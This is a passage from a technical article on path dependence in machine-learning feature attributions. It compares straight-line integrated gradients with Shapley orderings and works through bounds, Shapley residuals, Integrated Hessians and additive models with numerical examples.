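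The straight line can also give a feature less credit when its final value rises, which is odd if the output never falls as that feature rises. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ from (0, 0) to (1, 3), it gives $x_1$ all the credit, which is 1. If $x_1$ rises to 4 instead, $x_2$ is the smaller feature along the whole line, and the attributions are (0, 3). The credit of $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0 even though the output rises from 1 to 3. Under the average over orderings, the credit of $x_1$ rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

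Friedman and Moulin proved in 1999 that the Shapley value is the only cost-sharing method that satisfies this monotonicity requirement together with additivity, dummy, scale invariance, anonymity and a continuity condition. Sun and Sundararajan suspected, but did not prove, that the result carries over to attribution. They also raise the problem that uniqueness theorems of this kind, including those for the straight line, require a method to satisfy the axioms for all cost functions, while an analyst has one particular model. For cost functions with increasing marginal costs, for instance, the straight line also satisfies the monotonicity requirement, so that requirement is no reason to reject it.

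The most serious objection to the orderings is that they use only the model's values at the corners of the box. They also pass through regions with little data more often than the straight line does. Ward and colleagues consider the orderings appropriate if a feature can only change all at once, as when a player joins a sports team, because adding half a player makes no sense. Most features in machine learning are continuous, so their intermediate values are meaningful.

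Sun and Sundararajan describe what happens between these two cases. Divide each feature's change into $m$ equal steps, and take the steps of all the features in random order. With $m=1$ this is the average over orderings. As $m$ grows, the random paths concentrate around the diagonal, and for sufficiently regular models the attributions approach those of the straight line. For $x_1^2x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the average attribution of $x_1$ is

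$$\frac{4m-1}{6m},$$

which is 1/2 for one step, 7/12 for two, 0.65 for ten and 2/3 in the limit. For this model, the choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether it makes sense for a feature to change partway before another one moves.

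## How far an interaction can move an attribution

The total of the attributions does not depend on the path, so if a change of path gives one feature more credit, the others together lose the same amount. For a model with a single interaction, such as $f = m\,x_1x_2$, the surface formula implies that the attribution of $x_1$ changes by $m$ times the signed area between the two paths, and the attribution of $x_2$ changes by the opposite amount. The area is positive where the new path runs above the old one.

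Ward and colleagues give this rule for models with many two-feature products, but they print the shift per unit of area as $m_{12}$. It should be $m_{12}+m_{21}$, because their sum includes both $m_{12}x_1x_2$ and $m_{21}x_2x_1$.

The same area appears when investment analysts compare a fund with a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark holds 20% of its money in an asset class and earns 5% on it, while the fund holds 30% and earns 8%. The class adds 1.0 percentage point to the benchmark's return and 2.4 points to the fund's. The standard method, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* describes, divides the 1.4-point difference into 0.5 for the larger holding at the benchmark's return, 0.6 for the better return at the benchmark's holding, and a "slack" term of 0.3. The slack term equals the area between the two ordering paths, so it is exactly the amount of credit that depends on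 the path, although Sun and Sundararajan say it yields no insight. On every monotone path, the larger holding gets between 0.5 and 0.8 points and the better return gets the rest.

### Paths that loop

If the path is unrestricted, there is no limit to the shift. For example, a path for $x_1x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can start with clockwise laps around the unit square, going up the left side, along the top, down the right side and back along the bottom. In each lap, $x_1$ gains 1 along the top, $x_2$ loses 1 down the right side, and the other two sides contribute nothing. A hundred laps followed by the straight line to (1, 1) give attributions of (100.5, −99.5). These still sum to 1, so they pass a completeness check.

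Small loops have the same effect but need more laps. A circle of radius 0.01 has an area of about 0.0003, so it takes about 3,200 laps to move one unit of credit. In any smooth model with an interaction, we can therefore give at least two features any attributions we like by circling enough times near a point where their mixed partial derivative is not zero.

Looping may be a concern for methods that get their paths from a generative model. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) allow any smooth path and note that the path integral is still defined when the path crosses itself. They prove that, under their axioms, the path integral is the only way to divide the credit for a given path, but the result does not limit the choice of path.

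They do limit the effect of small errors in a path. Their method trains a network to predict the velocity at which an input should move from random noise to a realistic image, then follows these predictions backwards from the explained input. By their Theorem 4.6, if the predicted velocity is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, each attribution is wrong by at most $C\varepsilon$ for some constant $C$. The area rule helps explain this, because two nearby paths enclose a thin strip whose width is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the theorem limits the interactions by assuming that the model's gradient changes at a limited rate. The theorem also assumes that the gradient's size is limited, because the two paths can start from slightly different reference inputs.

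The theorem does not give a value for $C$, and the standard estimate of how far two such paths drift apart grows exponentially with how quickly the velocity varies from place to place. Zhang and colleagues test their method on ResNet-18, an image classifier that does not meet the theorem's conditions because it is built from ReLUs, so its gradient jumps at kinks.

### A bound for monotone paths

On a monotone path, a feature can pause but never reverses direction, which limits how much its attribution can change. Let $\Delta_i = x_i - x_i'$ be the change in feature $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be the largest value of $|\partial_{ij}f|$ in the box between the two inputs.

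Compare two monotone paths at moments when $x_i$ has the same value on both. Another feature $x_j$ can have different values at these moments, but both lie between its reference value and its final value, so they differ by at most $|\Delta_j|$. This difference changes the slope $\partial_i f$ by at most $M_{ij}|\Delta_j|$. Adding up over the other features limits the difference between the two slopes, and integrating over the distance $|\Delta_i|$ that $x_i$ travels gives

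$$\big|A_i^{\gamma_1} - A_i^{\gamma_0}\big| \;\le\; \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,|\Delta_i|\,|\Delta_j| .$$

Pauses make no difference, since a feature gets no credit while it stands still.

For the product $m\,x_1x_2$ with $m>0$, the bound is $m|\Delta_1||\Delta_2|$. The two orderings differ by exactly this much, so no smaller bound of this form can hold for all models. For other models, the bound can be loose. For example, for $x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the bound allows a difference of 1, but on monotone paths the attribution of $x_1$ only ranges from −1/4 to 0. Both orderings give 0, and the straight line gives −1/6. The lowest value comes from moving $x_1$ halfway, then $x_2$ all the way, and then $x_1$ the rest of the way.

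Because each term contains two changes, halving every change cuts the bound on path dependence to a quarter or less, while the attributions typically fall by about half. Cheng proves a related result for nearby inputs. If we multiply each feature's change by its partial derivative at the midpoint of the straight line between the inputs, the sum of these products approximates the change in output. For a sufficiently smooth model, the error shrinks with the cube of the distance.

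The argument also covers paths with limited backtracking. Suppose a path stays in the box and $x_i$ travels a total distance $L_i$, counting both directions. Comparing the model's slope in $x_i$ at each point on the path with its slope at the same $x_i$ and reference values for all other features shows that the attribution of $x_i$ is within $L_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}|\Delta_j|$ of the attribution it gets when it changes first. A feature that goes to its final value, returns to the start and goes to its final value again travels three times as far, so this bound triples. In the looping example, each lap adds 2 to the distance.

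### Changing first and changing last

We can calculate the exact extremes if all the interactions work in the same direction. Suppose that all features rise and that no mixed partial derivative is negative in the box. Raising $x_j$ then never lowers the slope $\partial_i f$. At any given value of $x_i$, the slope is smallest if the other features still have their reference values and largest if they all have their final values. Integrating over $x_i$ gives, for every monotone path,

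$$f(x'\text{ with }x_i\text{ changed}) - f(x') \;\le\; A_i^\gamma \;\le\; f(x) - f(x\text{ with }x_i\text{ changed back}).$$

The left side is the credit $x_i$ gets when it changes first, and the right side is the credit it gets when it changes last. Calculating both for all $n$ features takes at most $2n+2$ model evaluations and no integrals.

If no mixed partial derivative is positive, the inequalities reverse. If some features fall, we can replace them with their negatives, which rise. This flips the signs of some mixed partial derivatives, so the general condition is on the sign of $\partial_{ij}f\,\Delta_i\Delta_j$.

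The term $-\text{debts}/\text{income}$ makes the mixed partial derivative of the lender's score positive, but income falls while debts rise, so each feature's attribution is highest when that feature changes first. The two orderings compared earlier therefore give the limits for all monotone paths, which are −0.375 to −0.250 for income and −0.250 to −0.125 for debts. On every monotone path, income lowers the score by at least as much as debts do.

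For multilinear models, a feature's largest and smallest attributions over all monotone paths come from orderings, even if the interactions have different signs. Sun and Sundararajan prove that, for such a model, every monotone path gives the same attributions as some weighted average over orderings.

We can find the weights by letting each feature jump at a random time, as we did for the straight line. The probability that a feature has jumped by time $t$ is now the fraction of its change that the path has completed by then. By the same argument as before, the expected attributions equal the path's attributions. The weight of an ordering is the probability that the features jump in that order. On the curve $(t, t^2)$, for example, $x_1$ jumps after $x_2$ with probability 1/3. In the product $x_1x_2$, the feature that jumps second gets all the credit, so $x_1$'s expected attribution is 1/3,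 which matches the integral.

### How much of an expenditure depends on the order

An example from Sun and Sundararajan shows how wide these ranges can be. A firm buys goods abroad, and its expenditure is the amount times the foreign price times the exchange rate. When these change from (4, 1, 1) to (5, 12, 1.5), expenditure rises by 86. Each row of the table sums to 86, apart from rounding.

| Order of changes | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
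|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, price, exchange rate | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| Amount, exchange rate, price | 1 | 82.5 | 2.5 |
| Price, amount, exchange rate | 12 | 44 | 30 |
| Price, exchange rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 |
| Exchange rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 |
| Exchange rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 |
| Average, and also the straight line | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |

All three quantities are positive and rise, so each gets its smallest share when it changes first and its largest when it changes last. Across all monotone paths, the amount's share ranges from 1 to 18, the price's from 44 to 82.5, and the exchange rate's from 2 to 30. The smallest shares sum to 47, so the paths differ only in how they divide the remaining 39.

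The largest shares, 18, 82.5 and 30, match the numbers we got earlier from the partial derivatives at the final values. That calculation credits every feature as if it had changed last, so its total of 130.5 is too high.

Sun and Sundararajan suggest using such attributions to set bonuses for the manufacturing department, whose efficiency affects the amount, and the procurement department, which negotiates the price. On every monotone path, the price would have the largest share, because its minimum of 44 is above the other two maximums. But depending on the path, manufacturing could be responsible for 1 or for 18, and the amount can count for more or less than the exchange rate. The straight line and the average over orderings agree exactly here, but we can't infer from this how much other paths differ.

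The general bound gives ranges of width 22.5, 44 and 33.5, while the true widths are 17, 38.5 and 28. Each range is too wide by 5.5, the product of the three changes. The midpoint shortcut gives 8.13, 61.88 and 14.63. These sum to about 84.6, less than 2% below the correct total, even though the price rises twelvefold.

### Attributions that change sign

A different path can also change a feature's attribution from negative to positive. Let $f = x_1(2x_2-1)$, with reference input (0, 0) and explained input (1, 1). Raising $x_1$ lowers the output when $x_2$ is below 1/2 and raises it when $x_2$ is above 1/2.

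| Path | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | −1 | 2 |
| Straight line | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | +1 | 0 |

The average over orderings also gives $x_1$ an attribution of zero. An analyst who saw only this average or the straight-line attribution might conclude that $x_1$ has no influence, but it affects the output for most values of $x_2$.

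A reversal like this requires the slope $\partial_1 f$ to change sign somewhere in the box. If the output never falls as $x_1$ rises, then $x_1$ never gets a negative attribution on a monotone path on which it rises. But a sign change does not guarantee a reversal. For $x_1(1-x_1)x_2$, the slope changes sign at $x_1=1/2$, but no monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives $x_1$ a positive attribution.

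An attribution's sign can depend on which features we use, even when it is the same on every monotone path. In another of Sun and Sundararajan's examples, an advertiser pays \$1 per click for 100 clicks on search ads and \$0.01 per click for 100 clicks on website ads. Later both prices double, and the website ads get 10,000 clicks. Spending rises from \$101 to \$400. If we treat the two kinds of ads separately, the higher prices account for \$150.50 of the increase on the straight line, and for between \$101 and \$200 on all monotone paths.

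But most of the clicks are now cheap, so the average price per click has fallen from 50.5 cents to about 4 cents. If our only features are total clicks and the average price, the price gets an attribution of about −\$2,397 on the straight-line path. Its attribution is negative on every monotone path, so comparing these paths would not reveal the problem. Sun and Sundararajan recommend calculating the attributions for each kind of ad, then adding them up.

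### How the straight line splits a product of powers

For a product of powers such as $x_1^2x_2$, the exponents determine the split on the straight line. Consider the term

$$T(x) = c\,(x_1-x_1')^{k_1}\cdots(x_n-x_n')^{k_n},$$

whose exponents sum to $K$. At time $t$, each difference is $t$ times its final value. The slope in direction $i$ times the change $\Delta_i$ is therefore $k_i\,t^{K-1}\,T(x)$, where $T(x)$ is the value at the explained input. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives feature $i$ the share $k_i/K$.

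Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, apply this rule to the Taylor expansion, which writes a model as a sum of such terms around a chosen point. They also show that the Shapley value splits each term equally among the features in it. One of their examples is a sum of six terms, with the reference input at zero. Three of the terms, $x_1$, $x_2^2$ and $x_3^3$, contain one feature each, so their credit does not depend on the path. If the explained input is (1, 1, 1), the other three split as follows:

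| Term | Straight line | Average over orderings |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| $x_1x_2x_3^2$ | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Whole model | (2.42, 2.08, 1.50) | (2.33, 2.33, 1.33) |

On an ordering path, the last feature of a term to move gets all the credit for that term, whatever the exponents are. The exponents only determine where the straight line's attribution falls between these extremes.

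The exponents must also be read after the model is written in terms of each feature's distance from the reference input. From (1, 0) to (2, 1), the output of $x_1^2x_2$ rises by 4. If we write $u = x_1-1$, the model becomes $x_2 + 2ux_2 + u^2x_2$, and $x_1$ gets $0 + 1 + 2/3 = 5/3$ from the three terms. This is 5/12 of the total, instead of the 2/3 that the exponents in $x_1^2x_2$ would give.

The rule is exact for polynomials but has limits for neural networks. A ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its kink, so Deng and colleagues suggest replacing it with softplus, a smooth approximation. The Taylor series of softplus around zero converges only within a distance of $\pi$, and this distance shrinks in proportion as we sharpen softplus to bring it closer to a ReLU. The two inputs can easily be further apart than that, and then adding more terms does not make the expansion more accurate.

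### Averaging over many reference inputs

Analysts often average attributions over many reference inputs, as Expected Gradients does with integrated gradients, so that no single reference dominates the explanation. Averaging can also cancel path dependence. For a product of two features, changing the path shifts a feature's attribution in one direction if both features rise or both fall on the way to the explained input, and in the opposite direction if one rises and the other falls. These shifts can cancel in the average, but Ward and colleagues think the symmetry this requires is "likely rare" for models with interactions.

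For $m\,x_1x_2$ we can calculate exactly when it occurs. With reference input $r$, changing $x_1$ last instead of first adds $m(x_1-r_1)(x_2-r_2)$ to its attribution. If the reference inputs have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the average gap is

$$m\big[(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2) + \operatorname{Cov}(r_1,r_2)\big],$$

where the covariance is positive if the two features tend to be high together among the reference inputs. If the features are uncorrelated, the average gap is therefore the same as for a single reference input at the mean. It vanishes only for explained inputs that have the average value of $x_1$ or $x_2$. The table gives the gap for $m=1$:

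| Reference inputs | Gap at (1, 1) | Gap at (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Only (0, 0) | 1 | 1/4 |
| Only (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 0 |
| Uniform over the unit square | 1/4 | 0 |
| Uniform on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Uniform on the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0) | 1/6 | −1/12 |

Even where the table shows a zero, the path can affect the individual attributions. The zero depends on using the same order for every reference input. If the reference inputs are spread over the whole square, choosing the order separately for each one can change the average attribution of $x_1$ at (1/2, 1/2) by up to 1/16.

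Averaging over explained inputs can also hide path dependence. If the explained inputs and the reference inputs are independent draws from the same data, the gap between the paths' attributions, averaged over all pairs, is $2m\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,x_2)$. This average is zero when the features are uncorrelated, even if the gap is large for most individual explanations.

Ward and colleagues also expect the straight line and the average over orderings to give closer attributions when the reference inputs are uniformly and independently distributed. For $x_1^2x_2$, the difference between the two attributions of $x_1$ is $(x_1-r_1)^2(x_2-r_2)/6$. When the explained input is (1, 1), this difference averages 0.028 for reference inputs spread over the square and 0.042 for those on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which supports their expectation. Both averages are well below the 0.167 for a single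 reference input at (0, 0), but a single reference input at (1/2, 1/2) gives only 0.021. Most of the improvement therefore comes from moving the reference inputs closer to the explained input, not from averaging.

Deng and colleagues suggest sampling reference inputs close to the explained input, with differences that average to zero. If these differences are independent, the average gap for the product is zero, but so are the average attributions. The average attributions are also zero for any linear model, because feature $i$ gets its coefficient times its average change, which is zero however large the coefficient is. In these models, averaging over such reference inputs removes the path dependence only by removing the attributions.

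## Measuring and separating the path-dependent part

An analyst can measure path dependence and report it next to the attributions, or give interactions separate attributions, instead of averaging path dependence away. A more drastic option is to train a model that has no interactions.

### A flow on the edges of a cube

Ordering paths run along the edges of the box between the two inputs. If we call a feature "off" at its reference value and "on" at its final value, we can treat the box as an $n$-dimensional cube with $2^n$ corners, where each step along an edge switches one feature on.

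*Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017) studies this cube for games, where $v(S)$ is the output when only the players in $S$ take part. The flow of feature $i$ assigns the change in output to each edge that switches $i$ on, and 0 to all other edges. It is the discrete counterpart of the feature's single-feature field. Adding up the flow along an ordering path gives the feature's attribution.

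A flow is conservative if its numbers are the differences of some function on the corners, called its potential. Stern and Tettenhorst prove that all $n$ flows are conservative exactly when each feature adds the same amount whichever others are on, which is the discrete version of Cheng's theorem for smooth models. In all other cases they split the flow into two parts,

$$d_i v = d v_i + r_i .$$

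Here $d_iv$ is the flow of feature $i$, $dv_i$ is the conservative flow closest to it in squared distance, and $r_i$ is the remainder. The remainder runs in closed loops, so the flow into each corner equals the flow out of it. This is a combinatorial Hodge decomposition. *Axiomatic and Probabilistic Foundations for the Hodge-Theoretic Shapley Value* (2021) points out that on a graph it amounts to the fundamental theorem of linear algebra.

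If we set the potential $v_i$ to zero at the corner where all features are off, its value at the corner where all features are on is the Shapley value of feature $i$. The number of ordering paths, out of $n!$, that use a given edge depends only on how many features are already on, so these counts are the differences of a potential. The remainder is orthogonal to every conservative flow, so it averages to zero over all orderings, leaving only the conservative part.

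For the product $x_1x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the flow of $x_1$ splits like this:

| Edge | Flow of $x_1$ | Conservative part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ switches on, $x_2$ off | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| $x_1$ switches on, $x_2$ on | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| $x_2$ switches on, $x_1$ off | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| $x_2$ switches on, $x_1$ on | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

The conservative part adds up to 1/2 in both orders. The remainder adds −1/2 if $x_1$ changes first and +1/2 if it changes last, so the attributions are 0 and 1. The remainder runs clockwise around the square with strength 1/4 on each edge, so its total circulation is 1, the same size as we found for the continuous field.

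The split depends on how much weight the least-squares fit gives to each edge. Stern and Tettenhorst illustrate this with a game in which player 1 has a left glove, players 2 and 3 each have a right glove, and a pair is worth 1. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. They stay the same if the weights depend only on how many players have already joined, but the remainders and the potentials at other corners change. If we halve only the weight of the edge on which player 1 joins first, player 1's share rises to 13/17.

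We can also delete corners, for example when some combinations of features never occur. If player 1 cannot join first, every remaining order gives player 1 all the credit, and the path dependence disappears. If player 2 cannot join first, the decomposition gives (1/2, 3/10, 1/5), while averaging over the four remaining orders gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). So the two definitions of the Shapley value, which agree on the full cube, can differ when corners are missing.

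### Shapley residuals as a warning

In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) propose reporting the size of $r_i$ alongside each Shapley value. They compare the models $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with independent reference inputs that average zero. Both models have Shapley values (1, 1, 1). The first model's residuals are all zero, but in the second, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have nonzero residuals. The residual for the second model's group $\{x_2,x_3\}$ is zero because these features interact only with each other.

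To compare features, Kumar and colleagues divide the length of the residual (the square root of its sum of squares) by the length of the discrete gradient. With two features there is a simple formula if we take the gradient to be the feature's own flow. Let $a$ be the feature's credit when it changes first and $b$ its credit when it changes last. The remainder has size $|b-a|/4$ on each of the four edges, so the ratio is

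$$\frac{|b-a|}{2\sqrt{a^2+b^2}} .$$

It is 0 without an interaction and 1/2 for the product. The maximum, about 0.71, occurs when $b=-a$, which makes the Shapley value zero.

Kumar and colleagues give an example of this worst case. An admissions model calculates $g + d - 2gd$ from gender $g$ and department $d$, each coded as −1 or 1, and admits applicants with a positive output. Both features average zero. For an applicant with $g=d=1$, gender contributes 1 if it changes first and −1 if it changes last, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet changing the applicant's gender would reverse the decision in both departments.

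Their experiment uses 20,560 records from a dataset on office room occupancy. They trained a decision tree of depth 3 on 75% of the records to predict whether the room was occupied from the hour and the light level. The tree separated occupied from empty rooms almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.991 (1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance). They then calculated Shapley values and residuals for 1,000 test records, using 50 records as reference inputs. A cluster of records with intermediate light levels had Shapley values near zero for light but large residuals.

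One of these records has hour 10 and light 320. The average predicted probability of occupancy is 0.24. It becomes 0.25 if we fix only the hour, 0.40 if we fix only the light, and 0.01 if we fix both. (The paper's text gives the last number as 0.25, but only 0.01 fits the changes in its diagram.) Light therefore adds 0.16 if it changes first and subtracts 0.24 if it changes last, for an average of −0.04. Light's ratio by the formula above is 0.69, close to the maximum. An analyst who saw only the −0.04 would probably dismiss light as unimportant for this prediction.

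A residual of zero is less informative than a large one, because residuals use only the corners of the cube. If all residuals are zero, the orderings agree, but other paths can still give different attributions. For example, with a single reference input at (0, 0), the function $x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ has zero residuals at (1, 1), although the straight line gives attributions of (−1/6, 1/6).

Correlations in the data can also produce large residuals in the conditional version of the Shapley value, even when the model has no interactions. For the additive model $x_1+3x_2$ at (1, 1), with standard normal features whose correlation is $\alpha$, Kumar and colleagues find Shapley values of $1+\alpha$ and $3-\alpha$ and residuals of length $2\alpha$. To detect interactions in the model, an analyst should use the interventional version.

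The calculation needs all $2^n$ corners, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether seeing residuals helps people make better decisions, and they warn that practitioners may find residuals as hard to interpret as Shapley values.

### Comparing three inputs

Shapley residuals describe one explanation at a time. Cheng's triangle curl checks whether explanations of the differences among three inputs are consistent. Let $A_{pq}$ be a feature's attribution for the difference $f(p)-f(q)$, calculated along a path from $q$ to $p$. The triangle curl is

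$$\kappa(p,q,r) = A_{pq} + A_{qr} + A_{rp} .$$

If it is zero for every three inputs in a set, we can give each input one score for that feature so that each attribution is the difference between two scores. This is always possible if the model is additive.

Suppose shop A sells 10 units at a price of 2, shop B sells 10 units at 4, and shop C sells 30 units at 4. Their revenues are 20, 40 and 120. The straight line gives these attributions:

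| Difference in revenue | Price | Units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C minus B | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| C minus A | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Price accounts for 20 of the difference between A and C when we go through B, but 40 when we compare them directly. The triangle curl is $0+20-40=-20$ for price and $80+0-60=+20$ for units. These must cancel because the revenues themselves are consistent. The surface formula gives the size of each curl as the mixed partial derivative (1) times the area of the triangle (20).

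We could avoid the inconsistency by explaining each shop against the same reference input and subtracting the results. With (0, 0) as the reference, the straight-line path attributes 10, 20 and 60 to price, half of each shop's revenue. The triangle curl is then zero for any model, so it no longer detects interactions. But this method attributes 40 of the revenue difference between B and C to price, even though both shops charge the same price.

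A zero curl between directly compared inputs is not conclusive either. Three inputs on a straight line always give zero because the triangle has no area. Cheng does not test the triangle curl on any data, so the paper does not show how large the curl is in trained models or which triangles an analyst should sample.

### Giving pairs their own share

Knowing that an attribution contains interactions does not tell us which features interact. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, address this with Integrated Hessians. Feature $i$'s integrated gradients attribution $\phi_i(x)$ is itself a function of the explained input, so they apply integrated gradients to it a second time. For $i\neq j$ this gives

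$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\; \partial_{ij}f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

The double integral averages the mixed partial derivative along the straight line, with weights. By completeness, all the $\Gamma_{ij}$ together, including those with $i=j$, sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. Each row sums to the ordinary attribution, so

$$\Gamma_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\Gamma_{ij} .$$

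Janizek and colleagues call $\Gamma_{ii}$ the main effect of feature $i$. In an additive model the terms with $i\neq j$ are zero, so $\Gamma_{ii}$ is feature $i$'s whole attribution.

For ReLU networks, the formula gives zero interactions because it misses those at the kinks. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus after training. A sharper softplus requires more points to compute the integral. Their bound for a one-layer network grows with the square of the sharpness.

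In the main test by Janizek and colleagues, the correct answer was a weighted sum of 20 of the 45 possible pairwise interactions among 10 features. They removed the interactions that a method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly the error rose. They ran this test with five kinds of interaction, including products, minimums and maximums. In the text, they claim that Integrated Hessians beat all existing methods on every kind. But in the caption for one kind, they make an exception for the Shapley interaction index, which averages a pair's mixed difference over settings of the other features. That index is much slower to calculate. They estimate that even an approximate version would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features.

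They also explained two models of movie-review sentiment. On the sentence "this movie was not bad", the language model DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and a smaller convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6%. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the smaller network's interactions were mostly negative. In a second application, a network predicted how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, using 12,362 measurements. Its predictions contained a strong negative interaction between the drugs Venetoclax and Artemisinin, which agreed with external data ($p = 0.00023$). One confirmed pair is encouraging, but it does not show how often the method reports interactions that are not real.

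The method does not cleanly separate main effects from interactions. For $x_1x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first pass gives $\phi_1 = x_1x_2/2$, and the second splits this equally, so all four values of $\Gamma$ are 1/4. Half the credit for a pure product therefore counts as main effects. The result also depends on the path, which here is the straight line in both passes. If we instead change $x_1$ first in both passes, $x_2$ gets all the credit each time, so $\Gamma_{22}=1$, the other three values are zero, and the method attributes nothing to interaction. Cheng remarks that each path represents a different view of how to distribute interactions among the features.

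We can avoid the path by giving the interaction to the pair as a whole. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, write the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of features:

$$f(x) = \sum_S f_S, \qquad f_S = \sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

For a pair, $f_S$ is the mixed difference. The lender from the earlier example can compare the applicant with the reference applicant without choosing a path: income alone gets −0.25, debts alone −0.125, the pair −0.125 and years +0.3, which sum to the total change of −0.2.

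A feature that changes first gets only its own term, while one that changes last also gets every interaction it takes part in. The Shapley value gives the feature an equal share of each interaction:

$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \tfrac13\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

Income therefore gets $-0.25-0.0625=-0.3125$, the average over orderings that we found before. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that we can't tell from the Shapley values alone whether a model consists of separate effects or of complicated interactions.

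The terms still depend on the reference input. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the whole change in $x_1x_2$ is interaction, but from (1/2, 1/2) each feature gets 1/4 and their interaction gets 1/4. There are also $2^n$ terms, and those for large sets are hard to estimate when we average over many reference inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction among $k$ features. With up to a million samples, they could estimate the interaction precisely for $k=3$. For $k=7$ they could detect it reliably but not measure it precisely, and small samples produced spurious terms for smaller sets. They therefore define explanations that stop at interactions of a chosen size and divide the larger ones among the remaining terms.

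### Models without interactions

We can avoid the problem of interactions by training a model that has none. A generalized additive model learns one curve for each feature and adds up their values. In a neural additive model, each curve is a small neural network. An explainable boosting machine builds the curves from many small decision trees, each of which uses one feature. It can also add terms for a few selected pairs of features.

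The main advantage of an additive model is that nobody has to choose a path. A feature's attribution is the difference in height between two points on its curve, which an applicant or regulator can check on a plot. In classification, the features' contributions usually sum to the log-odds, so attributions are path-independent for log-odds but not for probabilities.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional Shapley values recover these curves exactly, up to a constant for each curve, even if the features are correlated. The conditional version requires independent features. To test this, they trained an additive model on travel data from a US census survey and explained it with Kernel SHAP, a standard program that approximates Shapley values. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned, including its steps. For an analyst who already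 has an additive model, a Shapley calculation is therefore useful only for checking the software.

An additive model may be less accurate than one with interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg compared an additive model with boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on two census datasets, one on credit risk in Germany, and the Iris flower data. The additive model did fairly well on all four, though on the more complex datasets some model with interactions usually did slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifier tended to do worse than the additive model, even though its interactions were very strong. Bordt and von Luxburg add that additive models with selected pairwise interactions reportedly match less interpretable models on many datasets.

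This evidence is limited because all four datasets are tables with few features, and the comparison predates current models for tabular data. It is also weak evidence about text or images, where additive models are likely to lose much more accuracy. For example, in a model that adds up one contribution per word, "bad" lowers the score of "not bad" by as much as it lowers the score of "bad".

The strongest reason for caution is that an additive model can hide interactions in the data. Suppose the true outcome is $x_1x_2$, with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best additive approximation is $\frac12x_1+\frac12x_2-\frac14$, which explains 6/7 of the variance. Its attributions from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are (1/2, 1/2) on every path. These are correct for the additive model, but they don't show that in the data, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 has no effect when $x_2=0$ and raises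 the outcome by 1 when $x_2=1$.

The approximation can get the direction of an effect wrong. In the admissions example, if all four combinations of gender and department are equally common, the best additive approximation of $g+d-2gd$ is $g+d$. This approximation rises with $g$ in both departments, but the true score rises three times as fast in one department and falls in the other. An auditor who looked only at the additive model's curves would miss the reversal.

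A useful check on an additive model is to train a second model that allows interactions. If the second model predicts much better on new data, the additive model is probably missing something. But similar accuracy does not prove that there are no interactions, because an additive model can fit an interaction well when features are correlated. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, the additive function $\frac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ fits the product $x_1x_2$ perfectly, but at $(0, 1)$ it predicts 1/2 instead of 0.

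Adding a few pairs to the model reduces this problem and keeps the path dependence in terms that we can see and name. We can then report the change in each pair's term without splitting it between the features. But, as Bordt and von Luxburg note, the terms are no longer unique once the model contains interactions. We can write the product as a single pair term, $x_1x_2$, or as

$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac14+\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big).$$

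The second form follows functional ANOVA, a common convention in which each pair term averages to zero over either feature when the features are independent. For the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first form gives the pair all the credit. In the second form, the pair term is 1/4 at both points, so the pair gets no credit and each feature gets 1/2.

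## Experiments that change the path

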